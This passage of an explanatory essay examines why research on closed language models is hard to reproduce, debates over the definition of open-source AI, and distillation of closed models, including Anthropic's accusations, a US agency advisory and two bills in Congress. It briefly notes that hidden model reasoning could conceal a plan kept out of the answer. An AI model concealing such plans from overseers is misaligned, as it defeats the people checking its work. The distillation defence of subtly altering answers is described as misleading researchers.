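In their example, a language model connected to a calculator does better at arithmetic than the same model alone, so an outsider who sees a chatbot multiply large numbers correctly can't tell whether the network learned to multiply. Refusals are just as ambiguous. If a chatbot declines a question about viruses, the cause could be its training, a line in the system prompt or a separate filter, so attributing the refusal to training is a guess.

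Only the owner can fix this, for instance by selling access to the bare model, as OpenAI originally did with GPT-3. Researchers can still test the product as a whole and report how well it did, as long as the version doesn't change. But they can't say why it did well.

### Answers without probabilities

Many tests depend on probabilities that users of a closed model can't see. In one of the paper's examples, Marissa forgets her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something instead. "Leaves" would be odd but workable, and "water" would be impossible. Suppose two models both continue the sentence with "clothes". The first gives "leaves" a probability of 0.01 and "water" 0.00001, while the second gives each 0.001. Only the first model's probabilities reflect that a sweater can't hold water, but both models give the same written answer.

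Asking the chatbot directly which word makes more sense changes the test, because the model must answer a question about language as well as predict it. Earlier studies suggest that this favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models, which closed models often are. Adapting a test to work with closed models may therefore bias the results in their favour.

Asking a chatbot how sure it is doesn't help much, because the confidence it writes down has no guaranteed relationship to the probabilities it computed. This matters a good deal if the question is a medical diagnosis. Some APIs return probabilities for the tokens the model wrote. But Michaelov and colleagues know of none that gives the probability of a token the user picks, now that the original GPT-3 and another early model, Jurassic-1, have been retired. None of these APIs exposes the model's internal activity.

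### What each kind of research needs

The table combines their summary of research goals with the advice on training data in their discussion and checklist. The examples are illustrations.

| Goal | Example | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? | When training data or code is also needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show that a behaviour exists | A chatbot once gave dangerous medical advice | Yes | Yes | Never |
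| Produce answers that can be checked | A mathematical proof | Yes | Yes | Never |
| Evaluate a model | Its score on a law exam | Only if the version stays fixed | Yes | To check whether it trained on the questions |
| Compare models | Which of two translates better | Only if the version stays fixed and the hidden parts are known | Yes | To check whether one trained on the test |
| Explain behaviour from outputs | Whether training on code improves reasoning | Only if all three problems are solved | Yes | To rule out other causes |
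| Study internal mechanisms | Which attention heads copy a name | No | Sometimes | To learn how training produced the mechanism |

Showing that a behaviour exists is a narrow goal. One dangerous answer proves that the system could give it on that day, but doesn't show how often it does so or whether it will next month.

According to the paper's summary, open weights are sufficient for explaining behaviour from outputs, but its checklist requires information about training data whenever a study attributes a behaviour to a feature of the model's design. The checklist is the better guide. If a Qwen model beats a Llama model of the same size at mathematics, the reason could be its architecture or that Alibaba trained it on more mathematics, and nobody can tell which from the weights alone.

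Overlap between the training text and the test can mislead even a simple evaluation. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* describes this danger for psychology, where researchers use a language model as a baseline. If a model that has only processed text does as well as people on a task, exposure to language might be all that people need for it too. But if the test items were in the training text, the model does well for the wrong reason, and researchers may mistakenly reject the idea that people rely on something more.

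Michaelov and colleagues want conferences to adopt their checklist and reviewers to treat unjustified use of a closed model as grounds for rejection. The checklist allows exceptions, such as studies of how people interact with the chatbots they actually use.

### The case for closed models

Some research questions are about the strongest models, which are closed. According to Mozilla, closed models held the top four places on a widely used index of model ability on 1 September 2026, and open-weight models held the next four. A researcher who wants to know whether any current AI can do a task would get a misleading answer from a weaker, downloadable model. A closed model's score is also a useful upper reference point for judging open models, even if nobody can reproduce it exactly.

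Realism is another reason to study closed models. Hundreds of millions of people talk to commercial chatbots, so a study of how chatbots persuade or mislead their users should generally test those products. *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* does not advise against closed models in general, because they often perform better or have features that open ones lack.

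Michaelov and colleagues reply that reported performance alone is no reason to choose a closed model, because the problems they describe also affect those reports. This seems too strict when a closed model leads by a large margin. If several groups find the same lead with different tests in different months, a hidden prompt or a silent update is unlikely to explain it, and someone who only wants the best available answer doesn't need to know which component of the system produced it.

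Open models also trail closed ones by only about four months on average, according to an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that Mozilla cites. A researcher could publish a finding about a closed model now, then repeat the experiment on an open-weight model once one catches up, so that others can check the result. Distilling the closed model is a worse solution, because student models don't reliably copy their teachers' behaviour.

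### What counts as open source?

Open weights fall short of what "open source" means to the Open Source Initiative, which added a definition for AI to its older one for software in October 2024. Anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To make those freedoms real, the developer has to release:

- the parameters;
- the complete code used to train and run the system, including the code that filtered the data;
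- "data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts training data by what the law allows, so providing "data information" does not always mean sharing the data itself. Developers must share any data that can be freely reshared. For data that is merely public, or that others could obtain or buy, they must say where to get it. For data that nobody may share, such as patient records, they need only provide a detailed description.

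Pythia, OLMo, Google's T5 and two models from the LLM360 project passed when volunteers tested the definition. BLOOM would probably have passed with a different licence. Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because of missing components, unsuitable legal terms or both.

Some free-software advocates think the Open Source AI Definition requires too little. Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, objected that the public can't reproduce a system without its training data. In Kühn's account, the Open Source Initiative compromised on this because it saw no point in a definition that no existing system could meet, and the compromise helped companies that wanted the label. Kühn was unsure where the line should be, and wanted the text published as recommendations until people understood the subject better.

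The Open Source Initiative argues that requiring the release of all training data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and rule it out in fields like medicine. Copyright law also differs between countries, so a text in the public domain in one may be protected in another.

Kühn has a point where research is concerned, because researchers need the training text itself, not just a description of it, to check whether a model was trained on an exam question. But a rule that every document must be legally shareable would probably have excluded Pythia, because its training set included books from a private file-sharing site. Pythia has supported more research of this kind than almost any other model.

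The two sides agree that publishing weights isn't enough. Mozilla checked sixteen notable releases in August 2026, and none met the 2024 definition. Its presentation of that result is a little confused, since it also lists the ten points of the Initiative's older definition for software, which don't mention training data. The finding is about the best-known releases, as Mozilla's introduction praises a Swiss model whose makers released the weights, data and training code. The finding fits the long fall in disclosed training data among the models people download from Hugging Face.

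A model's licence is not a reliable sign of openness. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) says that half of the ten most-used models in an earlier edition of Mozilla's report had a licence the Initiative approves, but warns that this doesn't make them open-source AI. Gabriel Toscano, a student at Duke University, examined about 20,000 models on Hugging Face and found that nearly 60% of those labelled "open" had no licence. Others had licences that limit some of the rights they grant. For example, a Qwen licence restricts products with more than 100 million active users, as Toscano explains in the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (2025).

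In response to this dispute, Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* treats openness as a matter of degree and scores data, code, weights and documentation separately. That suits researchers better than a single label because they need to know which component is missing. The Open Source Initiative's definition may still change. Its *Open Source AI Salons* (November 2026) reports on the first of a series of meetings about the definition's future.

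### Does openness move power away from large companies?

David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker made a different objection in *Open (For Business)* (2023). They accept that open models can offer transparency and let people reuse and extend them. But building and deploying a large model also takes computing power, data, paid labour and a way to reach customers, and a few companies control most of these. Outsiders who improve an open model may strengthen the company that released it, which can cite the model's openness when it lobbies against regulation. On this view, even a perfectly documented model does little to shift power away from these companies.

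Stasenko (2026), in *The Commons we have not (yet) created*, makes a similar comparison with software. Open-source programmers had the laptop, internet connection and time they needed. They also had the GPL, a licence that requires anyone who distributes a modified program to pass on the same freedoms. Stasenko, who runs the AI company Pleias, says weights have no equivalent. The Open Source Initiative's definition does permit such a condition, but its legal force would depend on whether weights can be copyrighted, and the Initiative takes no position on that.

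EleutherAI's history partly supports the critics, because each of its main model families was trained on computers lent by a company. BLOOM and the Swiss model are better evidence for the other side, because they were trained on public supercomputers. *Language Models as a Challenge for Business Ethics* argues that open models can counter concentrated power, since universities, small firms and civil-society groups would otherwise depend on a few providers. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) is also optimistic, but it criticizes the poor empirical evidence and expects a healthy ecosystem to require significant action by many parties.

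The argument about power has little bearing on whether a finding is valid, because anyone can repeat a measurement made on Qwen's weights, whoever profits from Qwen. It matters more for whether researchers will have future open models to study, since a company that publishes one model can withhold the next.

### Models released with their data

A few groups publish nearly everything about their models. Ai2 released *Olmo 3* in November 2025 with what it calls the whole "model flow", the stages and materials that produced the model, so that researchers can trace it back to its training data. Marin, a community project, publishes its training data and procedures along with its weights. Hugging Face makes SmolLM, a family of small models, and the Swiss AI Initiative makes Apertus, a public model. The European Open Source AI Index, which scores data, weights, code and documentation separately,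 includes a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, a 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 and a 70-billion-parameter Apertus.

On 30 November 2026 Ai2 released Olmicro, five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters trained with one consistent recipe. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) describes it as following Pythia in letting researchers with modest hardware study how models learn. All of these models are small compared with the leading ones. Kimi K3 has about 40 times as many parameters as the 70-billion-parameter Apertus, so mechanisms found in the fully open families may not carry over to the largest systems.

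The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes a study in which researchers inserted new information into Olmo's training data and watched the model memorise and forget it. As with Pythia, the published checkpoints and training text let researchers change something and resume training from partway through. They can also search the text to confirm that the inserted information is new.

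Researchers with only a model's final weights could fine-tune it on invented facts and test its recall. But forgetting depends on what the model trains on afterwards, and they would have no record of what data to use.

A model could meet the Open Source Initiative's definition and still not allow this experiment. Under the definition, checkpoints are only an example of what a developer might release, and a description can replace data that can't be shared. Researchers planning such a study should check that the checkpoints and training text are available, however the model is labeled.

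## Should distilling a closed model be restricted?

Alpaca, GPT4All and s1 were trained on answers from models whose owners sold access but kept the weights private. The owner of a closed model sets terms for what customers may do with its answers, and every customer accepts them. In 2026 the US government began to consider whether these terms need the backing of federal law.

### What do the terms forbid?

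Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, customers may not use the service to build a competing product, "including to train competing AI models". OpenAI's services agreement bars customers from using output to develop models that compete with its own, unless a "Permitted Exception" applies. OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023) included one such exception, for models that mainly sort or label data. OpenAI's *Education Terms* go further and forbid users to collect output automatically. A student with an account under the education terms would break them by running a script to save 52,000 answers, even before training a model.

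The word "compete" is ambiguous. A small model that labels the parts of an argument hardly competes with ChatGPT, but a general chat model that anyone can download might, even if a university trained it only for research. Alpaca's developers read the clause cautiously and allowed only academic use of their model.

A customer who breaks these terms commits a breach of contract. The owner can close the account and sue for losses, but a breach is not a crime in itself. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, states plainly that distillation is not illegal. Other laws might cover some cases, though none fits well:

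- US copyright protects work by human authors, so a chatbot's answer generally has no copyright to infringe.
- The main federal computer-fraud law punishes unauthorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that it does not cover people who obtain information they are entitled to see and then misuse it. An honest customer who trains a model on the answers is probably in that position, while someone who lied to get an account is not.
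- Trade-secret law requires a secret, and the owner sells the answers to millions of people.

*How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) concludes that computer-fraud and trade-secret law are probably not enough against large, state-affiliated campaigns. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that existing law is enough, but its remedy is sanctions rather than lawsuits. A company suing in an American court has to prove its claim and then collect from a defendant in China, while the government can impose sanctions without doing either.

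### Ordinary research and mass collection

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training on Claude's output. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Fortune (2026) described this as an accusation of violating corporate law, but Anthropic's post refers to its terms of service and its regional restrictions (it does not sell Claude in China).

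The table sets these figures beside three projects whose developers published their methods.

| Who collected the answers | Teacher | Answers or exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, for Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 52,000 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, for s1 | Gemini Flash Thinking | 59,029 |
| Nomic AI, for GPT4All | GPT-3.5-Turbo | about 1 million |
| DeepSeek, as alleged | Claude | over 150,000 |
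| Moonshot AI, as alleged | Claude | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax, as alleged | Claude | over 13 million |

Whether distillation is research or an attack depends less on volume than on whether the collector lied to gain access and whether the resulting model competes with the teacher. Nomic collected more than six times as many answers as Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek, and described the project in a public report. The counts aren't strictly comparable, because one exchange with a coding agent can be far longer than a chatbot's answer. An academic who uses one account under their own name to train a small model has at worst broken a contract, while a company that does the same for a commercial product has almost certainly broken one. False accounts add deception, which the law treats much more seriously.

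Much Chinese distillation is done openly. AsiaOne reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a paper in 2024 on turning about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. The researchers also warned that relying on distillation could stifle original work. In 2025, Alibaba researchers published a description of how they used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models.

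### The September advisory and the Chinese reply

In February OpenAI complained to the House select committee on China that DeepSeek was training on the output of American models. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that in April the White House science office issued a memorandum on distillation by foreign entities, most of them in China. In July the office's head, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3.

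The most detailed accusation came in September, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, and said that DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the cost of this data.

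The agencies' list of models deserves some scepticism. They say DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the listed models came out. Claude 3.7 was released in February 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may mean later updates of R1 and V3, but then the list is weak evidence of how DeepSeek built the versions that made it famous. They also accuse Moonshot of distilling gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a permissive licence.

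Outsiders can't check most of the other claims either. Anthropic says it traced each campaign with high confidence, partly by matching account records to the companies' staff, but only Anthropic holds those records. It also competes with the companies it accuses. Still, several American companies have reported similar campaigns, and Alibaba's published papers confirm that it trained on OpenAI's output. Large-scale distillation therefore probably took place, but it is much less certain how much it contributed.

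China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, accused Washington of double standards, saying that American companies distil Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures. The foreign ministry spoke of "unfounded accusations and smears", as quoted in Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). According to a US official cited by AsiaOne, Chinese officials had said in private talks in July that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

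The charge of double standards is only partly fair. DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that permits distillation, so an American company that distils R1 has the owner's consent, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have refused consent for their models. But the ministry is right that the technique is the same in both cases. Anthropic and the US agencies don't dispute this, and both call distillation a legitimate method.

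### Two bills in Congress

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, on 15 April 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 after a session on 22 April, according to *AI Distillation Attacks* by IAPS, an AI policy institute. The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

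The text that Huizenga introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The querying must also meet one of three conditions:

1. It gets around the owner's access controls, identity checks or geographic limits.
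2. It uses fraudulent or unauthorised credentials.
3. It violates terms that specifically prohibit using output to train another model.

The word "or" joins the three, so breaking the terms alone is enough. Officials may infer the purpose of the queries from their volume, timing or concentration on particular abilities. The State Department would publish a list of attackers. A committee of agencies would consider adding them to the list of foreign companies that face US export restrictions, and the president could freeze their American assets.

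The bill covers only foreigners. Its main targets are entities in, or under the control of, "countries of concern" such as China and Russia, but its definition of an "entity of concern" also includes any foreign person who conducts a model extraction attack. On a literal reading, a Canadian doctoral student in Toronto who trains a chat model on GPT's answers, in violation of OpenAI's terms, is an entity of concern, while an American doing the same thing is not. The State Department would probably never pursue the student, but the text leaves that to its discretion.

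H.R. 8283 calls training that follows the model owner's terms a legitimate research method and excludes it from the definition of an attack, but has no separate exemption for universities, safety research or open-source work. It does not restrict distilling open-weight models, because it protects only closed ones. The bill could still affect researchers who have never used a closed model. If the government froze Alibaba's or DeepSeek's American assets, it is unclear whether Americans could keep using those companies' open-weight models. The bill's exceptions to the sanctions cover only UN obligations, humanitarian aid, and intelligence and law-enforcement work.

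The Center for Data Innovation supports the bill but objected in July, after the committee vote, that its definition relies too heavily on terms of service. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on such criticisms, explains that these are private contracts that differ between companies and can change often. The proposed fix would define the offence as deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, require a published summary of the evidence against each listed company, and explicitly protect open-source development and safety research. This would improve the bill, because the definition would no longer cover the student in Toronto but would still cover a company with thousands of false accounts.

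A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, is much milder. Republican Pat Harrigan and Democrat George Whitesides unveiled it in October. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports that the bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define these attacks and distinguish them from ordinary sharing among developers of open models. That gives open-source work more protection than H.R. 8283 does. How the standards would treat a university that collects answers from a closed model depends on NIST's definition.

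### The case for restriction

The economic argument for restriction is that a company that pays for research should be able to earn the money back. Harrigan told Johnson that rivals can stay six to twelve months behind the leaders for 5% to 10% of the spending. That is a politician's estimate, but the problem is real, because the owner charges roughly the same for an answer whether the customer reads it or trains on it. If the 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens of output at $15 per million tokens, Anthropic would have collected about $480,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of developing a leading model. If everyone could buy a leading model's abilities at that price, fewer investors would pay to create them.

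This worry depends on how much distillation can copy. Experiments that train only on another model's text outputs show large gains at mathematics and narrow tasks but small gains elsewhere, and they start from an already strong base model. A developer that distills a closed model therefore still has to pay for most of its own model's development.

Anthropic also argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep its teacher's safeguards, such as those against helping to make biological weapons. This is plausible because refusals rarely pass to a student unless the training text contains them, and people who prepare that text often remove them, as Nomic did for GPT4All. However, the student's developer can add new safeguards, and the teacher's would not last long in any model with public weights. This danger comes from capable models without effective safeguards, and distillation is one of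 several ways to produce them.

The national-security argument for restricting distillation concerns both who uses the resulting models and how many advanced chips it takes to develop them. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) covers a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, which found that Chinese military researchers had trained systems on output from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) calls distillation a loophole in US export controls because a Chinese company can copy an American model's abilities with fewer advanced chips than it would need to develop them. A former Alibaba engineer gave Reuters a similar explanation of distillation's appeal, saying that one expensive query yields an example that a team can reuse many times.

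Anthropic draws a different conclusion from the same facts. It argues that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, so the practice is a reason to keep the controls and does not show that they have failed. Both claims can be true if distillation saves some computing but still needs a lot. Neither Anthropic nor FDD Action gives a figure for the saving, which would determine how much restricting distillation adds to the restrictions on chips.

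### The case against

Supporters of restriction sometimes fail to separate distillation from its abuse. Hansen describes distillation as a process that uses false accounts, though companies distil their own models every day and most academic distillation involves no deception. Fedasiuk wants the government to impose sanctions for fraud but not restrict distillation itself, partly because a ban could not work. Anyone who can read a model's answers, including a legitimate customer, can turn them into training data.

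The terms also bind only the people who accept them. Users post chatbot conversations on public websites, and anyone can download these posts without accepting OpenAI's terms. Gudibande and colleagues trained their 2023 models mostly on such posts. Ordinary web text contains chatbot output too, which is probably why OLMo-3-32B sometimes called itself GPT before any instruction training. A strict ban on training with a closed model's output would cover nearly every developer that trains on recent web pages.

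Critics also find it odd that these companies object to copying. Johnson notes that media organisations, artists and others are suing American AI companies for training on their work without permission or payment. One company's unfair use does not excuse another's, so this comparison does not show that distillation is harmless. But it makes it hard to defend a law that protects chatbot answers more strongly than books, because writers have copyright in their books, while OpenAI and Anthropic generally have none in their models' answers.

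Restriction could also hurt the developers who comply with it. An American group that publishes open-weight models and obeys the terms gives up a useful source of training data, while a foreign competitor that ignores them does not. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, has therefore called for US open-weight laboratories to distil closed models as well. H.R. 8283 would not stop them, since it applies only to foreigners, but the closed models' terms forbid it, so the laboratories would need the owners' consent or risk being sued.

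*Distillation Under TRUST* (Thakker, 2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, outlines a way to distil closed models with their owners' consent. Thakker worries that capable Chinese open-weight models are winning over developing countries, and proposes a "corridor" for trusted distillation between the United States and India. Under a licence, the owner could charge for training rights and require the student's developer to keep certain safeguards. Owners might still refuse to license a student good enough to take their customers, though such a student would compete best with the Chinese models.

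The benefits of restriction depend on how much distillation has helped Chinese companies, which is disputed. The US agencies call distillation the core of those companies' strategy, and a US official told Reuters that Washington regards it as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms and data. Lambert thinks the public evidence shows little effect on the finished models. Fedasiuk expects stopping the attacks would slow Chinese progress but not halt it.

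The figures for DeepSeek support Lambert's position. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic reports are fewer than a fifth of the 800,000 samples DeepSeek used to train its small R1 students, and DeepSeek could generate those samples itself. The 13 million exchanges reported for MiniMax are harder to dismiss. Anthropic also says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers to provide rewards for reinforcement learning. Published experiments mostly measure the effect of training on a teacher's text, so they provide little evidence about how much a strong grader helps. An experiment could settle this by training two copies of one model with the same reinforcement learning, using a closed model to grade one copy's answers and an open-weight model to grade the other's.

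### Defences that also hinder researchers

Owners can protect their models without any new law, but several of the ways they do so make the models harder to study. The simplest is to return less of the model's output. For example, hiding the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Luna deprives distillers of the worked steps that are most useful for training a student. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether the model reached its answer by sound steps, or whether its reasoning contained a plan that was kept out of the answer. Distillers can partly get around this by training on plausible reasoning that another model writes for Luna's answers, but that invented reasoning is not evidence of how Luna works.

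Withholding probabilities has a similar drawback. It denies distillers a richer training signal, but it also prevents researchers from running tests of likelihood and confidence.

In a newer defence, companies "subtly alter" their responses to people they suspect of distilling, as the NSA, CISA and FBI advise. This is worse for researchers than a refusal, because a refusal is visible. Suppose a model would answer 90% of an exam correctly, but its owner mistakes the test for distillation and makes a random tenth of its answers wrong. The researcher would measure about 81% and have no reason to doubt the result.

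A detector is likely to mistake benchmarking for distillation, because the two look alike. Anthropic lists heavy volume in a few areas and highly repetitive prompts among the signs of an attack, and someone who sends 14,000 exam questions in the same format produces both. Even an accurate detector would mostly catch honest people if distillers are rare. In a hypothetical case where one of 1,000 heavy users is a distiller, and a detector flags 95% of distillers and 1% of everyone else, it would flag about eleven people, ten of them innocent. Anthropic says it wants countermeasures that don't degrade the service for legitimate customers. Whether that is possible depends on error rates that no company has an incentive to publish.

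Anthropic has also tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups. Identity checks seem the least harmful of these defences, since an honest researcher can pass them and then work normally. They still cause delay, and they favour people at well-known institutions over independent researchers. In return, a model's owner could promise verified researchers unaltered answers from a fixed version of the model, along with the probabilities and reasoning hidden from other users.
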